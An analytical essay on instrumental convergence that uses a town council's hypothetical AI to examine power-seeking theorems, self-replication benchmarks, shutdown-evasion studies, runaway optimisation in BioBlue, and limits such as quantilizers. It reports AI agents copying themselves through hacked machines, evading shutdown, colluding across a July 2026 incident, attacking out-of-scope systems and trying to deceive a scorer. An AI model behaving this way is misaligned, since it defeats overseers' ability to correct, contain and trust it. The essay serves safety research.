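They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a position *s*, they calculate

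Power(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V* is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts *R*, the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there. The discount rate γ sets how much a reward at the next step counts compared with one now. The average covers all the reward assignments under consideration.

Suppose rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent stays for good in whichever outcome it picks. The corridor behind the second door leads to three outcomes, and the best of them has an average reward of 0.75. Collecting that reward at every later step is worth 9 × 0.75, or 6.75. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a power of 0.75, compared with 0.5 behind the first door.

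In many such models, shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, so shutting down leads to only one outcome, while staying on can lead to several. This is why Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown in these environments. Their theorem on which choices tend to be optimal requires that the larger set of options contain a copy of the smaller one, with the states relabelled, and that the agent can't reach either set by some other choice.

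A short horizon can remove the tendency. If γ is zero, the agent considers only the next step's reward, so the three outcomes at the far end don't affect its choice. When each door opens onto a corridor with its own random reward, the agent picks the corridor with the higher reward, which is behind each door half the time.

An action that leads to more power isn't always optimal more often. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3. With random rewards, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, and the second two thirds of the time.

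### From optimal agents to trained systems

The theorem applies to agents that choose perfectly in a world with a finite number of states, each with a reward. Turner and colleagues leave extending the theory to the policies real systems learn for later work. Training also doesn't pick goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he was close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the share of rearrangements of his values that favour a crime, but it wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

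The number of outcomes also depends on how they are described. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the door example, this would be like putting a hundred rooms behind the first door, in each of which the agent counts a different flock of sheep. The best outcome then lies behind that door 100 times in 103. Either most agents would choose to count sheep, in which case the danger has an easy remedy, or a sensible agent would treat all the rooms as much the same. Thorstad has sympathy for the second answer, but if it is right, we can learn little about what a real agent will do from the number of outcomes behind a door.

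In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney offers a version that relies less on counting. An agent that stays on can usually do nothing and so produce the same result as one that is off. Staying on then offers everything that shutdown offers and more. Dreamland doesn't affect this argument, because nobody has to decide how many rooms there are.

Tarsney considers agents with randomly generated goals. This means that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. He then compares four ways in which one position can give such an agent more power than another:

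| What the stronger position offers | How an agent with random goals chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Everything the weaker position offers, and something more | It is likelier to take the stronger position |
| An improvement on the weaker position in every direction | It is almost certain to take the stronger position |
| A larger set of prospects, after relabelling the outcomes | It is at least as likely to take the stronger position, but perhaps no likelier |
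| An improvement in every direction, after relabelling the outcomes | It is likelier to take the stronger position |

The third row shows how extra choice can be useless. Suppose one plan gives the town a 1/2 chance of a clinic, a 1/3 chance of a library and a 1/6 chance of neither. A second plan lets the system choose between two lotteries. One gives a 1/3 chance of the clinic and a 1/2 chance of the library, and the other gives a 1/6 chance of the clinic and a 2/3 chance of the library. The second plan offers more choice, but a system that prefers the clinic will take the first. A system with a random goal is as likely to prefer the clinic as the library, so neither plan has an advantage.

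Money and computing power can come close to the second row because they help with most goals. Real choices rarely fit it exactly, since taking one thing usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle every choice when all we know is that the goals are random in his sense. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 3 in 12 and leaves the rest at 1 in 12 each. To predict which position the agent will choose, we need to know something about its goal. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers the first position, which is worth 1 to it, while the second is worth 11/12. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second position, because 3/12 is more than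 1/9.

Near-absolute power is an exception to much of this. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would have little reason to prefer any other position. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining such power. It may be fairly uninformative in a world of many strong rivals.

Whether an agent has reason to seek power also depends on how well it can do without it. In a simple example, the worst outcome has a value of 0 and the best has a value of 1. A successful bid for power leads to the best outcome, and a failed bid leads to the worst. If ordinary cooperation is worth 0.6, the agent does better by bidding when its chance of success is above 60%. If cooperation is worth 0.99, that chance must be above 99%. A goal that the agent can almost completely achieve with the council's help is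 therefore safer than one that always leaves most of the possible score out of reach.

### From useful power to disempowered people

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

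He argues that the theorem doesn't establish the strongest claim, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner and colleagues conjecture this but don't prove it. Their definition of power also fits an agent that wants to be in the best position to save the whales. Tarsney likewise notes that power need not come at anyone's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and all would give way to anyone who asked for different toppings, each has complete power over the order. People compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way.

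Critics can accept that superintelligent agents may have some biases without accepting that they would be driven to take over. As Thorstad summarises him, J. Dmitri Gallow finds that such agents may tend to favour choices that keep options open. But an agent can have this tendency without trying to maximise the chance that its options stay open. Disempowering people might even close options, by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney adds that Gallow accepts some convergent instrumental goals but does not count power-seeking among them, and cites Nate Sharadin as sceptical of instrumental convergence arguments more generally.

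Thorstad is right that a tendency to keep options open does not show that agents would disempower humanity. But his bank example is less reassuring about the council's system. He refrains because he has several values that compete with money, whereas the council gave its system a single total to maximise. Thorstad expects language models to behave better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. This is somewhat reassuring, but a system can understand a value without holding it, and behavioural tests give better evidence than a conversation.

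Tarsney observes that Gallow and Thorstad mainly find a lack of support for convergent power-seeking and don't claim to show that agents will avoid it. They want more information about an agent's motives before anyone predicts that it will seek dangerous amounts of power. The council has some of this information because it wrote the goal. It can't be sure that training instilled that goal, but it can ask what a system that had learned it perfectly would want.

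### Four goals for the town

Suppose the council is considering four specifications:

| Goal | Limit on the score | When results count | Whose wellbeing or wishes count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise happiness for ever | None | Always | Any mind, anywhere |
| Reach a set level | An average rating of 8 | At the survey in ten years | The 10,000 people on the register |
| Act only this year | 100,000 points | Until 31 December | The 10,000 people on the register |
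| Follow residents' requests | Each request succeeds or fails | Until the request is complete | The resident who asks |

The goal of maximising happiness for ever gives the strongest reason to gather resources and make copies. If a data centre can hold 10,000 software minds, each with 10 points of happiness a year, it adds 100,000 points a year, and the hundredth such centre adds as much as the second. Useful work never runs out, so only physical limits and the drawbacks of copying restrain the system. If points in the distant future count as much as points today, a permanent gain of one point a year eventually outweighs any one-off loss, including that from a long fight with the council.

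The goal of reaching an average of 8 gives the system no reason to create new minds or to push residents on to 9, but it still gives a reason to add data centres as insurance. Suppose the town will reach 8 if the system is running and will otherwise miss it. With the same data centres as before, each extra one cuts the chance of missing the target to a tenth of what it was. Under a goal that counted every extra point, home care for the elderly could be a better use of money than the fourth data centre. Under this goal, once the average is on course for 8, more home care adds nothing to the score unless it makes success more certain. The system therefore has no better use for leftover money than making success slightly more certain. Bostrom's agent, which aims to make 32 paperclips, has the same reason to keep using extra resources.

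A system whose goal covers only this year has little reason to make slow investments. Suppose a new data centre lowers the score by 500 points through lost services and adds 100 points a year. The net result is a loss of 400 points after one year and a gain of 500 after ten. But a deadline also makes speed more valuable, so the system might run hundreds of copies in November if they can finish useful work by December. It would also have no reason to avoid harm that residents will first notice in January.

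If the system may act only this year but its goal counts results in every later year, it has a strong reason to use its remaining months to set up a successor. It could train a proxy, persuade the council to renew it or sign a fifty-year contract. If its goal counts only results up to 31 December, none of this raises its score.

If the system's goal is to follow residents' requests, its reasons to gather resources and make copies depend on what they ask for. Booking a hospital appointment takes a telephone line and ten minutes of computing, but a request to make everyone happy for ever brings back the first goal in full. The council would also need to avoid telling the system to fulfil as many requests as possible. That goal is again a count of units, which the system could raise by encouraging trivial requests and running more copies to answer them.

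Even a modest version gives some reason to hold resources in reserve, because the system doesn't know what residents will ask for next. Suppose one budget would let it provide a single service, another would let it provide any one of three others, and the next request is equally likely to be for any of the four. It can meet the request three times in four with the second budget and once in four with the first. So it will prefer to have spare money and computing power if holding them has little downside. This is close to the bias that Gallow accepts. The bias becomes dangerous if the system prepares for every possible request by neglecting the residents who are asking now.

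### Which features produce the pull

The council might try to outweigh the pull with a deduction of 10 million points if the system ever overrides one of its decisions. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for agents that value some achievable goal enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering people. Whether the deduction prevents this depends on three features of the goal:

- **Unlimited scope.** If all software minds count, a million of them at 10 earn back the deduction in one year.
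- **A long horizon.** Suppose only the register counts, but for ever, and its members never die. If overriding the council keeps residents at 10 when they would otherwise be at 6, the system gains 40,000 points a year and earns back the deduction in 250 years. If the goal ends after ten years, it can gain at most 400,000 points, so the deduction holds.
- **An open-ended scale.** If ratings have no maximum and the system can raise each resident's by 1,000 points, it gains 10 million in a year, even with a fixed register.

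Discounting the future can shorten a long horizon. If points lose 5% of their value a year, a gain of 40,000 points every year for ever is worth 800,000 today, far less than the deduction. But discounting doesn't make an agent stop expanding after a certain date. Bostrom points out that if an agent discounts the benefits of launching a spacecraft far in the future, it discounts what it gives up for the launch by the same factor. A launch that would be worthwhile now can therefore still be worthwhile then.

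Removing one feature may not be enough. The agent that cares only about its home planet can still have reason to take the resources of the whole universe, and a goal with a ceiling can still lead a system to keep gathering resources to make success more certain. How far this goes depends on how much gathering them lowers the system's own score. A small gain in certainty won't justify another data centre if building it means fewer nurses for people on the register and nurses still raise the score, but even a tiny gain will justify it if the system can take the electricity from people whose lives don't count. A goal can also penalise resource use directly. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the goal of using as few resources as possible as an example that limits an AI's growth.

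An evaluator should ask for plans at several budgets and look for the point where the system has no further use for money. If it would spend 30 units, then 300 and then 3,000, and each increase pays for more computing power, the goal has no natural stopping point. The evaluator can also offer resources that belong to people outside the register and check whether the system's calculation includes the loss to those people. The evaluator should also ask what the plan does with copies and spare equipment after the work is finished, because keeping all of them needs a reason.

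The council can also estimate how much the system's score would fall if someone switched it off. If residents would be at 10 with the system running and at 6 without it, switching it off lowers the score by 40,000 points a year. If the goal adds up wellbeing over this year alone, the loss is about 3,300 points with a month left and zero after 31 December. If the goal adds up wellbeing forever, without discounting, the loss has no limit, and a system that really held that goal would use almost any amount of resources to stop the council from controlling the switch.

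## What tests of present AI systems show

The arguments about resources and copies, including the theorems, concern what a capable planner would do if it held a given goal. Only experiments can show whether present systems behave that way. Most experiments so far use language models as agents, meaning that a surrounding program lets the model run commands and see the results over many steps. Reports often merge three questions: whether a system can copy itself, whether it tries to when nobody has asked, and whether it turns a limited goal into an unlimited one. The answers can differ, since the town's system might copy itself flawlessly on request but never otherwise, or might push ratings far past an agreed target while being unable to start a second copy.

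### Whether a system can copy itself

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two language models could already replicate themselves. The models came from Meta and Alibaba, and anyone can download their *weights* (the learned numbers that make up a model). A trial succeeded if the model, without human help, started a separate copy that worked the same way and kept running. Alibaba's model succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Meta's in 5 of 10. With so few trials, the true success rate of Meta's model could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

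A LessWrong critique of the study, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, points out that the researchers told the models to replicate, and that this took about 30 steps of routine work such as copying files and starting programs. In a more alarming version, the researchers informed the system of a planned shutdown, but they also told it to copy itself, and the critic found no figures for how often it succeeded.

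OpenAI and Google had rated their own models at the lowest level of risk for self-replication, and the disagreement is partly about definitions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, expects a system to earn money and buy more computing power before it counts as replicating autonomously. According to the critique, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o (the safety document published with the model) reported a 0% success rate over 100 trials on these harder tasks. The Fudan result is therefore best read as early evidence of a modest ability.

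The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks results on 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench, the institute's benchmark for self-replication. The tasks cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The tasks are simplified, however. Outside the laboratory, a system would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing, which the institute thinks current models are unlikely to manage. They do best at obtaining money and computing power and struggle with the later stages.

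This unevenness makes the average hard to interpret. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first two stages, 40% at the third and 20% at the fourth. Its average is 60%, but its chance of completing all four in a row is only about 6.5%. If it can make 20 independent attempts without anyone noticing, however, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 74%.

By May 2026 researchers were testing whether AI agents could carry out every step of replication. Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* describes agents that broke into other machines on a test network and started a working copy there. Two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family copied their own weights. The larger one succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, depending on the weakness it had to exploit, and the smaller one reached 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also reached 33%, and Anthropic's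 Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in about 5% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

Claude and GPT cannot access their own weights, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model. Strictly speaking, Opus 4.6 did not copy itself, but the new machine also received a copy of the original agent's instructions. A different model working on the same instructions is the kind of proxy agent that Omohundro described, and the council should count it as replication.

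The difference does affect how far the copying could spread. Palisade found that a successful copy could attack a new target, but those later attacks depend on Qwen's skill. If Opus 4.6 has one attempt at installing the smaller Qwen model, and each copy then has one attempt at making another, the first copy appears 81% of the time, the second 27% and the third 9%. The number of copies keeps growing only if each one makes more than one other on average. At a success rate of 33%, each copy would need to find at least four vulnerable machines powerful enough to run it.

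The researchers had built weaknesses into the target machines, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the agents would perform against well-defended networks. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about agents escaping by themselves. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, a commentator notes that malicious software has copied itself for decades, but that he knows of no case outside a test in which it used a language model to do so. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports the researchers' concern that switching off one infected computer would no longer stop an attack if the AI already had working copies elsewhere. That concern applies whether or not a person told the AI to copy itself.

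### Whether it copies itself without being asked

Palisade instructed its agents to replicate, so its results cannot show whether they would have done so without being told to. In its December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute said there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

These results are more reassuring if the models had many chances and didn't know someone was watching. If a system makes no unwanted copies in 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The institute also searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for models that deliberately underperformed. It found none that reasoned openly about doing so, but in a few cases a model noticed that it was in a test and acted differently. If models can do that, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

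Some researchers now test whether AI agents will copy themselves without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which an agent looks after services on a cluster, a group of machines that share work. The agent has a realistic and achievable task, and nobody mentions copying. Demand stays high or resources run short, and the agent has the tools to start copies of itself if it decides that they would help. The researchers call such a decision "autonomous intent".

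That phrase may be too strong. Engineers routinely add copies of a service when demand rises, and a language model that has learned from their writing will probably do the same. If the town's system starts a second copy during a flu outbreak because residents can't get through to the clinic, it might be doing what the council would want. The test does distinguish being able to start a copy from starting one unprompted, but a system could do the latter out of ordinary diligence.

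*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) addresses part of this problem by measuring how often uncontrolled copying happened, and how severe it was, in more than 20 language-model agents under realistic working conditions. It argues that a high success rate at copying is not the same as a risk of copying, and reports that significant risks were common among the agents. To see why frequency and severity need separate measures, suppose the flu outbreak calls for six copies of the town's system and the council simulates it ten times. The system starts six copies in seven runs, eight in two runs and 40 in the last. It copies itself successfully every time and makes too many copies in 30% of runs. But 34 of the 38 surplus copies come from the last run, so the council should examine that one.

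Even a large surplus doesn't show why the system produced it. The system might have misjudged demand, repeated a command that seemed to fail, or sought spare capacity because its goal rewarded certainty. Only the last is the instrumental reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

Tests of self-preservation have a similar difficulty, because the prompt can invite the behaviour. Futurism recalls a simulation in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after learning that it would be shut down, and a study by Palisade in which models evaded attempts to deactivate them. In another study, some models sabotaged the code that would have shut them down. If a scenario gives a model a goal, a threat to that goal and an obvious means of escape, the model may continue the story as similar stories usually go. The prompt's role was even clearer in the Fudan shutdown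 test, because the researchers had asked for the copy.

The objection weakens the inference from these tests to a standing desire to survive. It does less to show that the behaviour would be harmless, because a real workplace can also contain a goal, a threat and a means of escape without anyone having planned it. The council could learn more by varying one condition at a time. Suppose it runs its system 100 times in each of four simulated settings, with these results:

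| What the council says about copying | Would a copy help the work? | Runs in which the system makes one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make a copy | No | 60 |
| Nothing | Yes | 45 |
| Do not make a copy | Yes | 12 |
| Nothing | No | 0 |

The 60 runs measure ability, and the 45 runs may just show sensible engineering. The 12 runs are the most worrying because, unless the system misread the rule, it put its task above the council's instruction. The result of zero suggests that the system doesn't make copies for their own sake. However, if the true rate were 3%, councils running the system 100,000 times a year would still get 3,000 unwanted copies.

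### Whether a limited goal stays limited

A target such as an average rating of 8 is meant to stop the system from pushing for more. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models respect such targets over a long series of decisions. They ran two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten times each on four simple tasks. Each run had 100 steps. At every step, the model could see the full history of its actions and rewards, and answered with one or two numbers.

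In one task, the model had to keep a level near a target while random changes moved it up and down. The model earned a point for each unit it added, but once the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of distance. Both models mostly managed this well, and they waited for the level to fall when it was too high.

Problems appeared when there were two levels to maintain, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second whether it needed more or not, and that level ended 227 units too high. In another run, the additions grew, usually by 5 units at a time, until the model was adding 325 units at once to a level almost 11,000 above its target. That addition earned 325 points, while the penalty for the excess was about 110,000 points. The model had seen such penalties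 throughout the run.

In another task, the models had to build up two stocks, with 10 units to allocate at each step. Each extra unit of a stock added fewer points than the one before, and the models lost points if the stocks became unbalanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first stock from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. Under the task's formula, those units were worth about 254 points over the whole run, compared with about 337 for an even split. The imbalance penalty in the last step alone was 460 points. When the researchers added a hint about balance to the instructions, the models did better but still sometimes failed.

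These failures differ from Goodhart's law because the measure was sound. The model would have scored higher by doing what the researchers wanted. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the failures resemble runaway optimisers, but they make no claim about the mechanism and offer several possible explanations. The models may fall back on maximising when they are unsure. Their training may have used a fixed weighted sum of different rewards, which often favours pursuing only one of them. Long repetitive tasks may also push a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour, or the models may imitate their own recent answers.

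Self-imitation seems to me to explain the details best. A system that predicts text and has just read 15, 20, 25 and 30 would probably write 35 next. In the run that ended 227 units too high, eight of the last additions were 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, which looks more like counting down than maximising. In a task about harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini kept taking 2, 3 and 4 units in turn while the stock stood at its maximum. It could have taken more, so a general tendency to maximise doesn't explain this. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much in the same task, so imitation may not be the whole explanation. Running the tasks without the history would help test this, because the current state contains nearly everything a model needs to choose well. If the excesses disappeared, imitation would be the likely cause.

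The evidence is also limited. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the runs they describe to illustrate failures. They report no overall failure rates, and some runs went well throughout. None of the tasks let the models copy themselves or take anyone else's resources. The study does establish that a model can understand a limited goal, follow it for a while and then stop following it. If the council had ended its test after 40 steps, it would have approved the model in the run that went wrong at step 42.

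### Pursuing a score in the July 2026 incident

The most detailed evidence about what capable agents pursue when nobody is directing them comes from the intrusion at Hugging Face that Lo and Zhao cite. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages, and their cooperation led to the intrusion. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and reasoning, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

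The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and recorded every motive each agent's reasoning seemed to express. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work, or access to it. Another motive, shared by 89 agents, was interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts, while 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or login details and 21 wanted to help the other agents. Understanding the scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60.

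Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into by the one route the instructions allow. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any task without doing the task. But they believed the scorer would read their records and reject an answer they had obtained improperly, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

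This is strong evidence that agents can pursue a proxy against the clear wishes of the people who set the task. The instructions had ruled out other methods, and many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. The case also adds to the usual picture of Goodhart's law, because the agents were trying to satisfy their own mistaken idea of the measure. Similarly, the town's system might tamper with residents' medical records if it wrongly believed that the council checked them, when in fact the council looked only at the survey. The risk would be greater if the council demanded an average of 9.5 and no honest plan could reach it.

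The interest in infrastructure and login details fits the argument for instrumental convergence, since the agents mostly wanted access as a means to a better score. A wish to survive is harder to find. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their run or make them fail their task, because the results would help the others. Many of these volunteers believed that the scorer would reject their answers anyway. One that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another called off a risky experiment because it might have spoiled the agent's own result, and a third tried to delay its experiment by two hours, then apparently agreed to go ahead. The agents seem to have weighed their own survival against other things, much as Bostrom suggested software agents might.

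The percentages are rough. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and more material than they could read, so they relied on AI agents to sort it and did not carefully check the classification of motives. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. About 95% of the agents in the incident were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. The 100 agents had all joined the attack, so they are weak evidence about the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour.

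None of the seven categories of motive was a wish to make more copies of oneself. AI agents compiled the list in a hurry, so it doesn't rule out that some agent had this wish, but the growth of the group has a simpler explanation. OpenAI launched the agents, and more of them joined as they discovered the messages. When an agent with little budget left found another with the same task and far more budget, it passed on its notes and let the newcomer take over the research.

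Ways of working spread among the agents, even though the agents had not copied themselves. One agent set up an inbox where others could leave it messages. About seven minutes later, a second agent looked at the inbox and then made one for itself.

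## Limiting how far the goal is pursued

Testing will probably miss some errors in a goal. The council can allow for these undetected errors by limiting how hard the system pursues its goal, how much it may change along the way, or how far it can resist correction.

### Stopping at good enough

A maximiser looks for the best plan, while a *satisficer* looks for one that is good enough. The council might tell its system to find a plan with at least a 95% chance of bringing the average rating to 8, and then to stop looking. The system would then have no reason to use more resources to reach 99.9%. If it were told instead to make an average of 8 as likely as possible, it would always have some use for another data centre, because that could raise the probability slightly.

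A satisficer may choose a modest plan and leave everything else alone, but its rule doesn't favour modest plans over others that are good enough. Suppose the system considers plans in order of length, shortest first. A sensible programme of clinics, buses and evening classes takes 400 pages to describe. "Start a program that raises ratings as far as possible with any resources it can get" takes one line. If that plan has a 95% chance of reaching 8, the system will accept it before it considers the clinics, and will therefore build a maximiser. The council could ban such programs, but it would have to define them, and a plan to hire a consultancy with the same aim might still be allowed.

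Making each extra point worth less doesn't help much. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an agent still tries to maximise a reward that rises more slowly. The paper also considers a reward that falls once the agent has enough. Under that rule, the town's system would lose points by pushing the average to 9, but it would still have a use for spare data centres as insurance.

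A satisficing rule can also protect things that the main measure leaves out. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a method for language models that maximises one objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. In the earlier example, the town had 30 units to divide between health care, social life and green space, and the council's measure ignored green space. If the council requires at least 8 units of green space, the system will choose 11, 11 and 8. True utility is then 9.46, compared with 7.75 without the threshold and 9.49 for an equal split. This rough limit recovers nearly all the lost utility, but only because the council knew that green space mattered. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces the overoptimisation of reward models.

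### Keeping several needs within ranges

A healthy body keeps its temperature within a narrow range rather than getting as warm as possible. The council could write its goal in the same way, with a range of 8 to 12 units for each of the three goods. For each good outside its range, the system would lose points equal to the square of the good's distance from the range. An equal split loses nothing, while 15, 15 and 0 loses 9 + 9 + 64, or 82 points. Extra health care can't make up for missing parks, and once every good is in range, more of any of them adds nothing to the score.

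The system may still go outside the ranges, as the small language models in BioBlue sometimes did. It may also satisfy the measure without meeting the need. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies artificial agents that earn reward by reducing an internal drive, much as eating reduces hunger. An agent's total reward over an episode equals the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so it can't exceed the drive the agent started with. Even so, the paper reports *wireheading* in several tasks, where agents obtained the reward by acting directly on the signal.

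Suppose the town's residents wear wristbands that measure loneliness from 0 to 10. The system can earn at most 10 points per resident, and it can earn all 10 by making the wristband stick at zero. The limit removes one reason for growth, because tampering with the same wristband again earns nothing, but the resident is still lonely.

The council also has to decide whether a range applies to every outcome or only to the average. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) uses expected values. A range on the expected value alone would be a loose requirement for the town, since a coin toss between no green space and 20 units has an expected value of 10.

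### Choosing at random among the better ordinary plans

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor for agents called *quantilizers*. Taylor's example of the problem is a maximiser that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer for the town would work as follows:

1. The council collects plans that competent town managers might choose, and estimates how likely a manager would be to choose each one.
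2. The system ranks the plans by the ratings it expects from them.
3. It keeps the best fraction *q*, perhaps the best 1%, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to the managers' probabilities.

*Embedded Agency* compares this to a heap of apples with one rotten. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good apple, but someone who optimises as hard as possible may end up with the rotten one.

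The method guarantees that expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the ordinary plans. The plans the quantilizer keeps made up a share *q* of the original probability, so it chooses a plan that managers would choose with probability *p* with probability at most *p*/*q*. Expected harm is the sum of each plan's probability times its harm, so it also grows by a factor of at most 1/*q*. With *q* at 0.01, a one-in-a-million risk of disaster rises to at most one in 10,000. This limit holds even if the council doesn't know which plans are dangerous or what kind of harm to look for.

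A smaller *q* improves performance but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the plans' expected effects on ratings follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 points:

| How the system chooses | Average gain in ratings | Highest possible chance of a disaster that ordinary plans cause once in a million times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any ordinary plan | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
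| From the best 10% | 0.53 | 1 in 100,000 |
| From the best 1% | 0.80 | 1 in 10,000 |
| From the best 0.1% | 1.01 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The best of a million plans | 1.46 | No useful limit |

Each further gain in performance requires giving up more safety than the last. Moving from the best 10% to the best 1% adds 0.27 points, and moving on to the best 0.1% adds 0.21, but each step makes the limit on risk ten times looser.

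Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. If the system makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. The problem is worse if a disaster takes several steps. Suppose it takes two, and managers would take each with a chance of one in 1,000, so they would take both one time in a million. Quantilizing each step separately can raise the chance of each to one in ten, and of both to one in 100.

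The system can restore the original limit by making a single random choice among plans for the whole year, but this greatly reduces performance. If the year contains 100 independent decisions of the kind in the table, choosing the whole year's plan from the best 1% gains only about 8 points, compared with about 80 from choosing each decision from its own best 1%. The gain is smaller because good and bad decisions partly cancel out in most ordinary years.

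The guarantee also depends on how good the ordinary plans are. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted set of plans would come from, and the council has no easy answer. If managers often cause some slow harm that nobody has noticed, the system may cause it up to 100 times as often. If engineers routinely start extra copies of busy services, the system will too. The system also can't use a better idea that no manager would think of.

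Choosing less strictly does not fully remove the tendency to seek power either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in its analysis. The earlier example of two doors shows why. One outcome is behind the first door and three are behind the second. If rewards are assigned at random, an agent that picks randomly between its two favourite outcomes still goes through the second door three times in four on average.

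*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making agents optimise less strongly is unlikely to add enough safety to justify the lost capability, since it weakens all of an agent's planning, including the harmless part. It describes shortening the planning horizon as more promising. Developers can train an agent without using any results beyond a set time, so that training does not reward elaborate long-term schemes. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with approval from an overseer, prevented language-model agents from gaming their reward over several steps. The overseer then has to recognise which first steps are worth taking, since the agent no longer learns from their eventual results.

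### Penalising changes in what the system can do

The council could instead let the system choose the best plan but deduct points for large side effects. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced a method that does this without a list of side effects. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains, the designer chooses several auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them. One version of the formula is

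Score(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀).

*R* is the main reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *a*₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal *i* after a given action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are holding money, controlling land and running computations. If the system does nothing, it could achieve 10 on each. Building a clinic adds 5 points to the main reward and shifts these figures to 9, 10 and 11, a total change of 2. Building a chain of data centres adds 8 points and shifts them to 30, 12 and 40, a total change of 52. With λ at 30, the clinic scores 3 and the data centres score −44. Given instrumental convergence, a sudden gain in money or computing power is a warning sign.

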